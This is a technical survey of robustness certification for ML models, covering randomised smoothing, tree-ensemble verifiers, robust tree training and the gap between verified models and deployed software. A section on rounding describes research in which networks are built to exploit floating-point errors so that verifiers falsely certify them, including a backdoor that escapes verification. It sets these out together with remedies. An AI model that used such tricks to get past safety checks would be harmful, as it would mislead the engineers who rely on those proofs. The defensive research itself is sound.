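Certified training does not scale to large image classifiers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a guarantee for randomised smoothing that applies to classifiers of any size. Others had already proposed the technique, but with weaker guarantees.

Take any classifier f, which they call the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds random noise to the input and returns the class that f is most likely to choose:

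g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c.

The noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every input value. If f chooses the top class with a probability of at least p_A, and p_A is above one half, then g returns that class everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and R is 1.16.

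The proof asks how quickly the top class could lose its lead as the input moves. The cloud of noisy copies moves with the input, but two clouds with nearby centres overlap heavily. Among all classifiers that give the top class a probability of p_A at x, the worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Even for that classifier, moving the input by a distance d leaves the top class with a probability of

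Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

In the example, this is 0.91 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.63 at a distance of 1. It falls to one half at 1.16, where another class could become the most likely. The argument depends on f only through p_A, so the size and design of the network don't matter. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the class probabilities alone.

### What an ℓ2 radius covers

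An ℓ2 radius of 1.16 sounds generous beside an ℓ∞ epsilon of 8/255, which is 0.031, but the two numbers measure different things. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If all of them change by the same amount, each can change by only

1.16 / √3,072 = 0.021,

or about 5/255. The same radius would allow 100 values to change by about 30 levels each. To cover the whole ℓ∞ ball at 8/255, R would have to be 1.74, and with σ = 0.5 that requires a p_A of about 0.99975.

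Readers can easily overlook the difference between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms when a table puts them side by side. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares the success of ℓ∞ attacks with certified accuracy at the same numerical ℓ2 radius. It warns that this is only a consistency check, because the certificate doesn't cover every ℓ∞ attack.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, with a standard accuracy of 67%. For a full-size photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, that radius allows an even smaller change per value, about a third of one brightness level if every value changes equally. At a radius of 2, the certified accuracy was 19% and the standard accuracy 57%. Larger σ gives larger radii but hides more of the image, so smoothing also has a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

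### Sampling confidence and run time

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program first runs f on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class. It then runs f on 100,000 new copies, counts how often that class appears and calculates a lower confidence limit for p_A. If the limit is above one half, the program uses it to calculate R; otherwise, the program abstains.

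They set the confidence so that each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Across 10,000 images, that permits an average of up to ten false certificates. A stricter level reduces the radius only slightly. If all 100,000 copies agree, the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ at the 0.1% level and 3.6σ at the one-in-a-million level. The number of copies matters more, since with only 100 copies the largest possible radius at the 0.1% level is 1.5σ, even if all of them agree.

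On 2019 graphics processors, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds and one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Engineers can certify test images before deployment, but a guarantee for each new camera frame would require the same computation while the system runs.

A prediction without a radius requires fewer copies. With 100 copies of each ImageNet image, Cohen and colleagues' program took 0.15 seconds per image and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. In Pai's braking system, an abstention on a sign counts as a miss, so abstaining on 12% of signs would use up almost all of the permitted miss rate. Newer processors shorten the delay, but the system still has to run the network many times per image.

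The certificate covers only g. The base classifier f may still change its answer after a tiny alteration, so the certificate gives no protection to a product that runs f once on each clean image. The deployed software must add the same noise and take the vote, and even then it only estimates g. The certificate rules out a switch to another class, but an attacker can still exploit the estimation. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie and make the program abstain most of the time.

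### Smoothing since 2019

Most networks perform badly on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. Newer methods put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The guarantee still holds because the theorem applies to any base classifier, including one made up of a denoiser and a classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, as the most effective denoisers.

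Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found a weakness in this design. If the diffusion model misestimates the noise, the cleaned image equals the original plus σ times the error. The classifier then receives images unlike those it was trained on, and the problem grows with σ. They searched for noise that increased the classifier's errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images. This gave the highest certified ℓ2 accuracy reported until then on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

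Other researchers have reduced the computation that randomised smoothing requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the input. It reports certification almost ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote and calibrates its predictions once on known examples.

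These shortcuts can change what the certificate means. Cohen and colleagues' confidence level applies to each input separately, however unusual the input is. Calibration like that in *RRISE* generally gives a guarantee that holds on average over inputs similar to the calibration examples. If the camera gets dirty or the weather changes, the guarantee may no longer hold. A reviewer should ask what a fast certificate assumes before comparing its radius with a slower one's.

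### Choosing between the two

| | Certified training and a verifier | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Deterministic, if the verifier is sound | Statistical, with a stated chance of error |
| Model size | Mostly small networks and small images | Any classifier, including large ones |
| Perturbation set | Usually an ℓ∞ ball or a box | An ℓ2 ball, with Gaussian noise |
| Cost of a certificate | Under a second to more than 1,000 seconds | 15 to 110 seconds in 2019, less with newer methods |
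| Cost of a prediction | One run of the network | Often 100 runs or more |
| What the proof covers | The network itself | The network with its noise and vote |

A statistical guarantee isn't a serious drawback in itself. Safety engineers already work with permitted failure probabilities, and they can make the chance of a false certificate very small. An unsound verifier can do more damage, because its error rate is unknown. The norm and the amount of computation needed at run time are usually better grounds for choosing a method.

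For a model with a few physical inputs, certified training is normally the better choice. Its perturbation set can match an error budget, such as the limits on altitude and speed, and the trained network runs as fast as any other. Smoothing could cover the box these limits define by certifying a ball that contains it. With two inputs, scaled so that each limit is 1, the ball needs a radius of only 1.41, but smoothing has no advantage if a verifier can already prove the property.

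For a large image classifier, smoothing may be the only way to get a certificate. It suits a threat that ℓ2 distance describes well, such as an attacker who can make only a small total change to the image. It is less suitable for a threat such as a sticker on a sign. Changing just 100 colour values by 200 levels each gives an ℓ2 distance of 7.8, far outside the radii that Cohen and colleagues certified on ImageNet. The same change also lies outside an ℓ∞ ball of 8/255.

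## Verifying a tree ensemble

Engineers can use a tree ensemble instead of a neural network when the inputs are sensor readings or rows of a table. A single tree is easy to verify because its output is constant within the box of inputs that leads to each leaf, but verifying a sum of many trees is hard.

### One tree

To verify one tree on an ℓ∞ ball or any other box, a program visits each leaf and checks, feature by feature, whether the leaf's box overlaps the perturbation set. If every overlapping leaf gives the required class, the property holds. Otherwise, any point where the set overlaps a leaf with a different class is a counterexample. The program visits each part of the tree at most once, so its running time is linear in the tree's size.

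The same pass can find the exact distance to the nearest counterexample, which is the shortest distance from the input to any box with a wrong class.

### Why ensembles are harder

Suppose a model has one input x, adds the outputs of two trees and chooses the positive class if the sum is above zero:

- Tree A gives +1 if x ≤ 5, and −2 otherwise.
- Tree B gives −0.5 if x ≤ 4.5, and +3 otherwise.

For an input of 4.8, the sum is 4. With ε = 0.5, x can lie anywhere from 4.3 to 5.3, and both leaves of each tree overlap this range. Adding the worst leaf of each tree gives −2 − 0.5 = −2.5, which doesn't show whether the prediction can change. But no input reaches both of those leaves, because x would have to be both above 5 and at most 4.5, so only the other three combinations of leaves are possible.

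| Range of x | Tree A | Tree B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 to 4.5 | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Above 4.5, up to 5 | +1 | +3 | 4 |
| Above 5, up to 5.3 | −2 | +3 | 1 |

The lowest sum is 0.5, so the model is robust. The first attempt failed because it treated two parts of the model as independent although they share an input. Interval bounds fail on networks for the same reason.

An ensemble of B trees of depth d can have up to 2^(dB) combinations of leaves, or 2⁵⁰⁰ for 25 trees of depth 20. Most of these combinations are impossible because the trees test the same features, but a verifier still has to find the possible ones. Devos, Meert and Davis (2021), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, credit Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) with showing that verifying tree ensembles is NP-complete, like verifying ReLU networks.

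*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows where the difficulty comes from, using the 3-SAT puzzle again. A tree of depth 3 can test the three variables in a clause and output 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. With one tree for each of m clauses, the sum of the trees reaches m only for an input that satisfies every clause, so a method that always found an ensemble's highest output quickly would also solve the puzzle quickly. Trees don't need the extra neurons used in the network version of this proof, because a threshold test turns every number into true or false.

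### Exact encodings and cliques

Kantchelian and colleagues translated the problem into mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which some network verifiers also use. As Chandra and colleagues describe it, the encoding has a yes-or-no variable for each threshold test and another variable for each leaf. Constraints keep tests on the same feature consistent and select exactly one leaf per tree.

In the example, let p be 1 if x ≤ 4.5 and 0 otherwise, and let q be 1 if x ≤ 5 and 0 otherwise. Tree A then gives q − 2(1 − q) and tree B gives −0.5p + 3(1 − p), so the sum is

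1 + 3q − 3.5p.

With p = 1 and q = 0, this equals −2.5. But any x that is at most 4.5 is also at most 5, so p ≤ q. This condition rules out that combination and leaves a minimum of 0.5.

A solver can also use the encoding to find the exact distance to the nearest counterexample, but this can be slow. Devos and colleagues measured average times from under 1 second to 44 minutes per input, depending on the dataset. At 44 minutes each, 100,000 inputs would take about eight years on one machine.

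Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) described the same problem as a graph. Each leaf that overlaps the perturbation set is a node, and an edge joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair is joined. A clique with one leaf from each tree is a combination of leaves that some input can reach. Checking pairs is enough because if every two boxes overlap, all of them share a common point. The example has four leaves, and the only two from different trees without an edge between them are A's −2 and B's −0.5.

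One method merges the trees in groups. It replaces two trees with a list of their overlapping leaf pairs and the sum of each pair's values, then adds up the worst value from each group. Merging all the trees gives the exact answer, while stopping early gives a looser but still sound bound. But the lists grow very quickly. When Devos and colleagues ran the method on ten inputs from one dataset, two rounds of merging took an average of 0.43 seconds per input and three took 11 seconds. Four rounds exceeded the program's 8 GB of memory.

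### Cutting the input into pieces

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built a verifier, VoTE, that partitions the input space instead. Its first version split the perturbation set by the leaves of the first tree, split each piece by the leaves of the second, and so on, discarding empty pieces. Each remaining piece was an equivalence class, a set of inputs for which every tree gives a constant output. VoTE then checked the property on each class.

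In 2019, verifying a tree ensemble was practical for models with few inputs. In one test, the model used six inputs to predict whether two simulated vehicles would collide. It took 42 minutes to check a random forest of 25 trees with a depth of 20 against changes to each of 3,000 test inputs. For images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, the method was too slow to let every pixel change, so the tests allowed changes only within one window of 5 × 5 pixels at a time.

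The next version avoided most of the cutting. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, describes a loop that first bounds the output on a whole piece, adding up the lowest leaf of each tree for the lower bound and the highest leaf of each tree for the upper bound. VoTE cuts the piece further only if these bounds neither prove nor disprove the property.

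In the example, the sum over the full range of x lies between −2.5 and 4, so VoTE would cut the range along tree A. For x up to 5, A gives +1 and the sum is at least 0.5, which proves the property for this piece. For x above 5, B can only give +3, so the sum is 1. This completes the proof without a cut along B.

On the collision task, this cut the time for a forest of 25 trees with a depth of 15 from 27 minutes to 2 seconds. It also let VoTE handle digits when every pixel could change by one brightness level. A forest of 50 trees with a depth of 10 took about two hours for the whole test set, but one with 75 trees didn't finish within the seven-hour limit. The difficulty varied widely between images, and in one of the longer runs a single image took 34% of the time.

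Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, developed a similar tool, silva, and proved that it is both sound and complete. The proof relies on the fact that a threshold test on one feature cuts a box into two smaller boxes, so a verifier that stores sets of inputs as boxes never has to approximate them. Interval bounds on a neural network, by contrast, usually lose precision with each layer. When silva finds an error, it can return a whole box of counterexamples.

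Ranzato and Zanella reported that silva was faster than VoTE, but they trained separate models for the two tools. In *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) repeated the comparison with identical models and a limit of 60 seconds per image.

| Model (digits) | Time, silva | Time, VoTE | Memory, silva | Memory, VoTE | Unsolved images, silva / VoTE |
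|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 50 trees, depth 10 | 6,664 s | 4,101 s | 51,344 MB | 127 MB | 33 / 20 |
| Forest, 75 trees, depth 5 | 9,710 s | 7,860 s | 51,328 MB | 68 MB | 91 / 84 |
| Boosted, 150 trees, depth 10 | 7,745 s | 6,795 s | 34,589 MB | 231 MB | 73 / 68 |

VoTE was somewhat faster here, but its lower memory use mattered far more. It finishes one branch of the search before starting the next, so it stores very little. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani could therefore run it on 32 processor cores at once, which cut the time for the forest of 75 trees from over two hours to five minutes. When the two tools solved the same number of images for a model, they also found the same number to be robust, which is good evidence that both work correctly.

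### Searching for the worst combination

Devos and colleagues wrote a verifier, Veritas, that gives useful results even if it stops early. It builds a combination of leaves one tree at a time. It bounds how bad the total for each partial combination could become by adding the value of the worst leaf still reachable in every remaining tree. It then always extends the partial combination with the worst bound.

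In the example, if we choose A's −2 leaf, the only compatible leaf in B is +3, so the lower bound on the sum is 1. If we choose A's +1 leaf, B's −0.5 leaf is still compatible, so the bound is 0.5. Veritas would extend the second choice, reach a complete combination with a sum of 0.5 and stop, because no other combination can have a lower sum.

If the search runs out of time, the worst remaining bound is still sound. A second search, which gives less weight to the trees not yet chosen, quickly finds real inputs with bad outputs. The gap between those outputs and the current bound shows how far the true answer could be from the bound.

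Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with an exact solver and the clique method on seven datasets. The table gives the average safe distance each method proved, as a share of the exact distance to the nearest counterexample.

| Dataset | Time, exact solver | Time, Veritas | Distance proved, Veritas | Distance proved, clique method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covtype | 37.3 s | 0.5 s | 99.2% | 56.9% |
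| Higgs | 2,640 s | 1.5 s | 88.1% | 46.3% |
| Digits, ten classes | 30.2 s | 2.2 s | 85.5% | 83.5% |
| Digits, only 2 and 6 | 0.7 s | 1.6 s | 95.1% | 91.7% |

A proved distance that is 88% of the exact one is often enough for a safety engineer. If the error budget requires an epsilon below an input's proved distance, the proof for that input is complete. The exact solver is needed only for inputs whose proved distance falls short of epsilon. Stopping the exact solver as soon as its bounds were within 20% of each other would have saved only 12 minutes of the 114 hours it took for all the experiments.

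Veritas can also search the whole input domain for unexpected outputs. Devos and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a shot in football would become a goal, then used Veritas to find the positions outside the penalty area where the model rated a goal most likely. Some were next to the corner flags. The training data had only 11 shots from there, but 8 were goals, probably because the people recording the matches counted a kick from the corner as a shot only when it went in or forced a save. The model had learned a quirk of the record-keeping, which a test set from the same source would not have exposed.

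### Accurate trees can be fragile

A tree's output jumps at every threshold, and ordinary training ignores how close the thresholds are to the data. Ranzato and Zanella trained forests on 48 measurements of the current in electric drives. One forest of 20 trees classified 99.9% of test inputs correctly, but when every measurement could change by 1% of its range, only 20.3% were both correct and robust. A requirement that covers such sensor errors would rule this model out.

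Training settings can affect robustness more than the size of the model does. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained a gradient boosting machine with 50 trees of depth 10 on handwritten digits, and so did Ranzato and Zanella. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 95.7% and 95.6%, but the first was proved robust to a change of one brightness level on 16% of images and the second on 94%. The likely cause is the learning rate, which sets how large a correction each new tree makes. When corrections are larger, crossing a single threshold changes the sum of the trees' outputs more. Ranzato and Zanella kept the default rate, while Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had raised it in their first study of the same tasks.

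### Training robust trees

Engineers can also train trees to be robust by changing the rule that chooses thresholds. Suppose the readings 1, 2 and 4.8 belong to one class, and 5.2, 8 and 9 to another. Ordinary training picks a threshold of 5, which separates them perfectly. But with an epsilon of 0.5, both 4.8 and 5.2 can cross that threshold, causing up to two errors. A robust splitting rule picks 3.5 instead. This threshold always misclassifies 4.8, but no reading can cross it, so it never causes more than one error.

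In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) compared eight training methods, including Groot, a robust splitting rule for forests, and Robust Boost, which changes what each new tree in a boosted ensemble is trained to correct. They measured robustness with the exact encoding of Kantchelian and colleagues. Each cell of the table shows the median accuracy on unaltered inputs, followed by the median accuracy under the worst permitted change.

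| Dataset and epsilon | Standard forest | Standard boosting | Groot forest | Robust Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, 0.00015 | 77% / 10% | 76% / 3% | 77% / 76% | 78% / 78% |
| Malware, 0.007 | 58% / 41% | 56% / 45% | 59% / 58% | 60% / 60% |
| Ionosphere (radar), 0.04 | 92% / 83% | 85% / 80% | 94% / 92% | 92% / 90% |
| Adult (incomes), 0.0033 | 85% / 84% | 81% / 81% | 85% / 84% | 85% / 85% |

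Groot barely reduced accuracy on these four datasets, whereas certified training greatly reduced the accuracy of networks for photographs. On the fraud data, Groot trained a forest in 2.5 seconds, while Robust Boost took 47 minutes.

Two things make these results look better than they are. First, Gerlach and colleagues chose each epsilon so that attacks would succeed on about 10% of the inputs that a standard forest had classified correctly. (Attacks succeeded far more often against the standard forest in the final fraud experiment.) This is a reasonable way to compare training methods, but it sets an easier test for datasets on which forests are fragile. A safety engineer has to base epsilon on the sensors' error, which may be far larger than 0.00015. Second, a model can become robust by nearly always predicting the most common class, as Gerlach and colleagues suspect some of their boosted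 models for fraud did. A model with 60% accuracy on two classes, as for malware, is also of little use, however robust it is.

Verification took 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the dataset. Groot forests took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, so verification takes most of the time when engineers try out many settings. Verification time grew roughly exponentially with the number and depth of the trees, and forests with a tenth as many trees were 10 to over 1,000 times faster to verify.

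Boosted ensembles were generally about ten times faster to verify than forests in this study, but the tuned models differed in size, and Gerlach and colleagues could not tell how much of the gap came from that. Ranzato and Zanella, by contrast, found that forests were faster to verify on the electric drives. Engineers should therefore time a verifier on their own data before choosing between the two.

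### Sensitivity to chosen features

A model is sensitive to a set of features if two inputs that differ only in those features can get outputs further apart than a stated gap. Unlike local robustness, sensitivity concerns only a few chosen features, and a verifier checks it over the whole input domain. Researchers developed the idea mainly for fairness, where the chosen features might be race or sex. In a machine, engineers could choose one sensor's readings and check whether a fault in that sensor alone could change the decision.

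Earlier tools looked for a single pair of inputs that differ only in chosen features but produce sufficiently different outputs. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) measure how much of the input space is sensitive in this way. The thresholds in an ensemble divide each feature into intervals, which together form a grid of cells, and the output is constant within each cell. A cell is sensitive if changing only the chosen features can lead to another cell with a sufficiently different output.

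Their example has two features with two thresholds each, which gives nine cells. A cell is sensitive if moving the chosen feature across one threshold changes the output by more than 80. When the second feature is below 2, moving the first across its threshold of 3 changes the output from 70 to −15. The two cells on either side of that threshold are the only sensitive ones, so the count is 2 out of 9.

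Counting pairs is harder than finding one, so the tool XCount estimates the total by sampling. With the settings used in the experiments, the estimate has at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count. The experiments covered ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6. XCount finished 1,552 of 3,194 cases within 30 minutes each, compared with 721 for the next-best method. It solved fewer than half of the cases with more than 400 thresholds.

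Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. A count of cells is a poor basis for such a limit, because the cells differ in size and some contain no realistic inputs. Two cells out of nine might cover almost every input the system receives in use, or none. The count is more useful for comparing versions of a model on the same grid. Naik and colleagues compared models for the income data this way and found that penalizing extra splits during training reduced the number of sensitive cells with little effect on accuracy.

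### Glitches

Chandra and colleagues define a glitch as a sudden reversal of the output while one feature rises and all the others stay fixed. It requires three inputs, x⁻ < x < x⁺, where the output falls and then rises, or rises and then falls. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance from x⁻ to x⁺.

The two-tree example has a glitch. As x rises past 4.5 and then 5, the sum jumps from 0.5 to 4 and then drops to 1. The glitch's magnitude is about 6, which is the smaller jump, 3, divided by the distance x must move to include both jumps, just over 0.5. The model is still robust at 4.8, because the sum never reaches zero. For a classifier, Chandra and colleagues search for reversals that change the class and then change it back.

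They argue that glitches point to real faults more reliably than robustness failures do, since every classifier must change its output somewhere. On one dataset, an existing tool found robustness failures near 258 of 2,200 test inputs. For 35 of these inputs, the training data contained examples of different classes just as close together, so the change of class was to be expected. For another 86, there was too little training data nearby to tell whether it was.

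In a breast-cancer model, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped and then rose again as a measure of deformed cell boundaries increased slightly. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an error. Searching for such reversals doesn't require labelled test data, but somebody has to know how the output should behave, because some real relationships do rise and fall.

Chandra and colleagues found glitches in all 15 models they searched. Detecting glitches is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4, but for ensembles of up to 1,000 trees with a depth of 8, a modern MILP solver finished most searches within about an hour and a half. Finding the largest glitch was harder. The solver ran out of time on five models, though it still returned the largest glitch it had found.

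### Trees or networks

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani introduced VoTE expecting verification to scale better for trees than for networks. Later results support this for models with few inputs, but not for images.

| | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Practical size | Tens of deep trees, or hundreds of shallow ones | Up to a few million parameters for small images |
| Practical number of inputs | From a few to several hundred | From a few to several thousand |
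| Best suited to | Tables and sensor readings | Images, and smooth functions of physical quantities |
| Exactness | Boxes represent the model exactly | Bounds are approximate until the verifier splits enough neurons |
| Main difficulty | Combinations of leaves | Neurons that can be active or inactive |

Handwritten digits give the clearest comparison between tree ensembles and neural networks. The most robust large forest in Ranzato and Zanella's main results was correct and provably robust on about 43% of the images, for a change of one brightness level. Kaulen and colleagues' certified network reached 93.73% for a change of about 76 levels (an epsilon of 0.3). The boosted ensemble reached 94%, but only for a change of one level. A network is therefore the better choice for an engineer who needs robustness on images.

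Gerlach and colleagues write that exact verification is generally possible for trees but not for state-of-the-art networks. The difference is smaller for models that a safety engineer would consider. In 2026, network verifiers settled every case for the small networks designed for aircraft collision avoidance, while tree verifiers can still time out on a forest of 75 shallow trees with 784 inputs. Either type can be practical to verify when it has a few physical inputs, and the choice depends more on accuracy and on how the output should behave.

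If a tree regressor feeds a controller that tolerates a change of at most t in its input, a jump larger than t in the regressor's output breaks the stability condition at inputs right beside the threshold, however small epsilon is. Engineers can use a verifier to search for the largest jump. If it exceeds t, they can smooth the output, retrain the model to have smaller jumps, or use a neural network instead.

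## Checking that the proof holds for the deployed software

A robustness proof applies to a mathematical function, which can differ from the code that runs in the product. Engineers usually convert the trained model to another file format, store its numbers with fewer digits and compile it for a small processor. They also add software that prepares the inputs and interprets the outputs. Any of these steps can change an answer that a verifier proved to be stable, and the verifier itself can have bugs.

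### Rounding and the order of addition

Most verifiers treat a network as a calculation with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

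A network layer adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and different processors and software libraries add them in different orders. The same network file can therefore give slightly different scores on a laptop and in a car. The difference doesn't matter for most inputs, but it can change the answer if the lowest margin in the perturbation set is close to zero.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases in two small image classifiers, using MIPVerify, the MILP verifier of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake. They darkened 64 test images until the verifier could only just prove robustness, then searched near the worst point for an input that the running software misclassified. They repeated this with five methods of calculating convolution layers, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified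 input inside the region that the verifier had proved robust. They found one in 32 of the 64 cases that used Winograd convolution, a faster method with larger rounding errors, and in 50 of the 256 cases that used the other four methods.

These failures prove that the verifier's claims were false, but they are little evidence of how often a camera image would cause one. Jia and Rinard chose the images deliberately and adjusted them in steps far finer than the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary picture.

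Rounding is more dangerous when an attacker designs the network. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a small network in which one rounding error switches the output between two very different values. The verifier MIPVerify certified all 8,500 versions of this network as robust with each of three solvers, although every version misclassified part of its input range. They also showed that an attacker could add the network to an ordinary digit classifier as a backdoor that the verifier would miss.

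Some verifiers round their bounds outwards so that the exact result always lies between them. *No Soundness in the Real World* shows that this isn't enough, because the deployed software calculates a rounded result, which may lie outside those bounds. The paper presents networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of the calculation, so that they misbehave only in certain environments. Every verifier tested gave wrong results for these networks. A company that trains its own network has little reason to expect a deliberate flaw of this kind, but one that buys a network from a supplier should consider the possibility.

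### Allowing for rounding errors

If rounding can change each class score by at most e, it can lower the margin by at most 2e. A proof that the exact margin is always above 2e therefore also holds for the deployed network. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about

n × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of the products' absolute values),

whatever the order of addition. For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 100, this is 0.006. A verifier can widen its bounds by this amount at every layer. Actual errors are usually much smaller, so the wider bounds will make some true properties impossible to prove. The formula also doesn't cover methods such as Winograd, which calculate different products. But it would expose Zombori and colleagues' network, whose enormous weights make the allowance larger than the margin.

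Most of the other remedies come from Jia and Rinard, who discuss the drawbacks of each. Zombori and colleagues proposed the last one in the table.

| Remedy | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|
| Prove the property for a slightly larger epsilon | Gives no guarantee, because a network can magnify rounding errors |
| Use exact fractions in the verifier | Probably slow, and valid only if the deployed network also calculates exactly |
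| Round outwards and model the deployed calculation | Needs a new analysis when the method of calculation changes |
| Restrict weights and layer outputs to coarse steps | Needs special training and verification methods |
| Add tiny random changes to the weights | Stops this particular attack, but perhaps not others |

Few tools offer such protection. Ladner and colleagues quote PyRAT's developers as saying that their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic, but only on ordinary processors.

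### Quantisation and compilation

Engineers often quantise a network, storing its numbers in fewer bits so that it runs faster or fits on a small chip. This can change the network much more than rounding does. The earlier two-feature classifier outputs "stop" when 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8 is positive, and it is robust at (0.5, 0.5) for any ℓ∞ change below 0.1. If the chip stores numbers in steps of 0.5, −2.8 becomes −3. The score then falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and the safe radius from 0.1 to 0.071. A proof that holds for the original model at an epsilon of 0.09 is therefore false for the deployed one, so engineers need to verify the quantised model.

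Quantisation can also remove rounding errors. If all weights and layer outputs are multiples of 1/16, every product is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the error in a sum stays below 1/512, the software can recover the exact result by rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256. Every processor then produces the same result as the verifier. But heavily quantised networks can be hard to verify, as the traffic-sign classifiers in the 2026 competition were.

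Compilers may merge neighbouring layers, reorder additions or replace a function with a faster approximation. Verifiers merge layers too, and Jia and Rinard used this to build a network for which CROWN, the method based on linear bounds, produced false robustness proofs. CROWN was safer than MIPVerify on their ordinary digit network. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images but none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds require a larger margin.

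Engineers can reduce the gap between the proof and the deployed software by verifying the last version of the model that a verifier can read. This is usually a file in ONNX, a standard format for exchanging networks. Engineers still have to compare that file's outputs with those of the compiled program. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA wants evidence that such conversions do not degrade the model's behaviour.

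### Software before and after the model

A mistake in units can undermine a proof more easily than rounding can. Image software often subtracts an average from each pixel value and divides by a constant, such as 0.25. A change of 8/255 in the picture then becomes a change of about 0.125 at the network's input. If someone gives the verifier an epsilon of 8/255 for the scaled input, the proof covers changes of two brightness levels instead of eight.

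Filters can also enlarge a change. One common sharpening filter multiplies each pixel by 5 and subtracts its four neighbours, so changing every pixel by one level can change the result by nine. A proof that covers changes of up to eight levels at the network's input would therefore not cover a one-level change in the camera image. Scaling, resizing and sharpening are usually linear, so engineers can add them to the network as a first layer and verify the combined network. If the software also limits values to the permitted range, two ReLU neurons per value can represent this step.

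Other code may process the model's output by rejecting low scores, merging overlapping boxes or taking a vote. The proof should cover that code's output, or engineers should verify the code separately, as they can with Pai's voting rule.

### Thresholds and sums in tree ensembles

A decision tree only compares numbers, and comparisons need no rounding if both numbers use the same format. But converting a threshold to a shorter format can change it. In 16-bit floating point, the representable numbers between 4,096 and 8,192 are four apart, so an altitude threshold of 5,003 m becomes 5,004 m. A reading of 5,003.5 m now takes the other branch. The tree's output can then jump by the full difference between two leaves, whereas a rounding error in a network usually changes the score only slightly.

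The sum of the trees' outputs can also be wrong. In the same 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048, so a long sum can lose many small leaf values. Engineers can fix both problems with little work. They can give the verifier the exact thresholds that the product stores, round inputs the same way, and store leaf values as integers, which add exactly unless the total gets too large.

### Errors in the verifier

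The 2026 competition penalised tools for incorrect results, including claimed counterexamples that the tool could not support. The table lists most of the tools penalised in the regular track.

| Tool | Penalties | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on text classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on text classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
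| ACT | 10 | 7 on slanted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate, an early prototype, had 955 penalties, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The penalty totals combine false proofs with unsupported counterexamples, although unsupported counterexamples are much less dangerous.

The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted set, so one tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Now the input must lie inside the set, with no tolerance. The organisers run it through a specified version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes networks, and check the output. If the output breaks the property only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool still gets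 its points, but the result does not invalidate another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds, so no test of this kind settles borderline cases for every computer. An engineer should treat a property whose result is borderline in this way as unproved.

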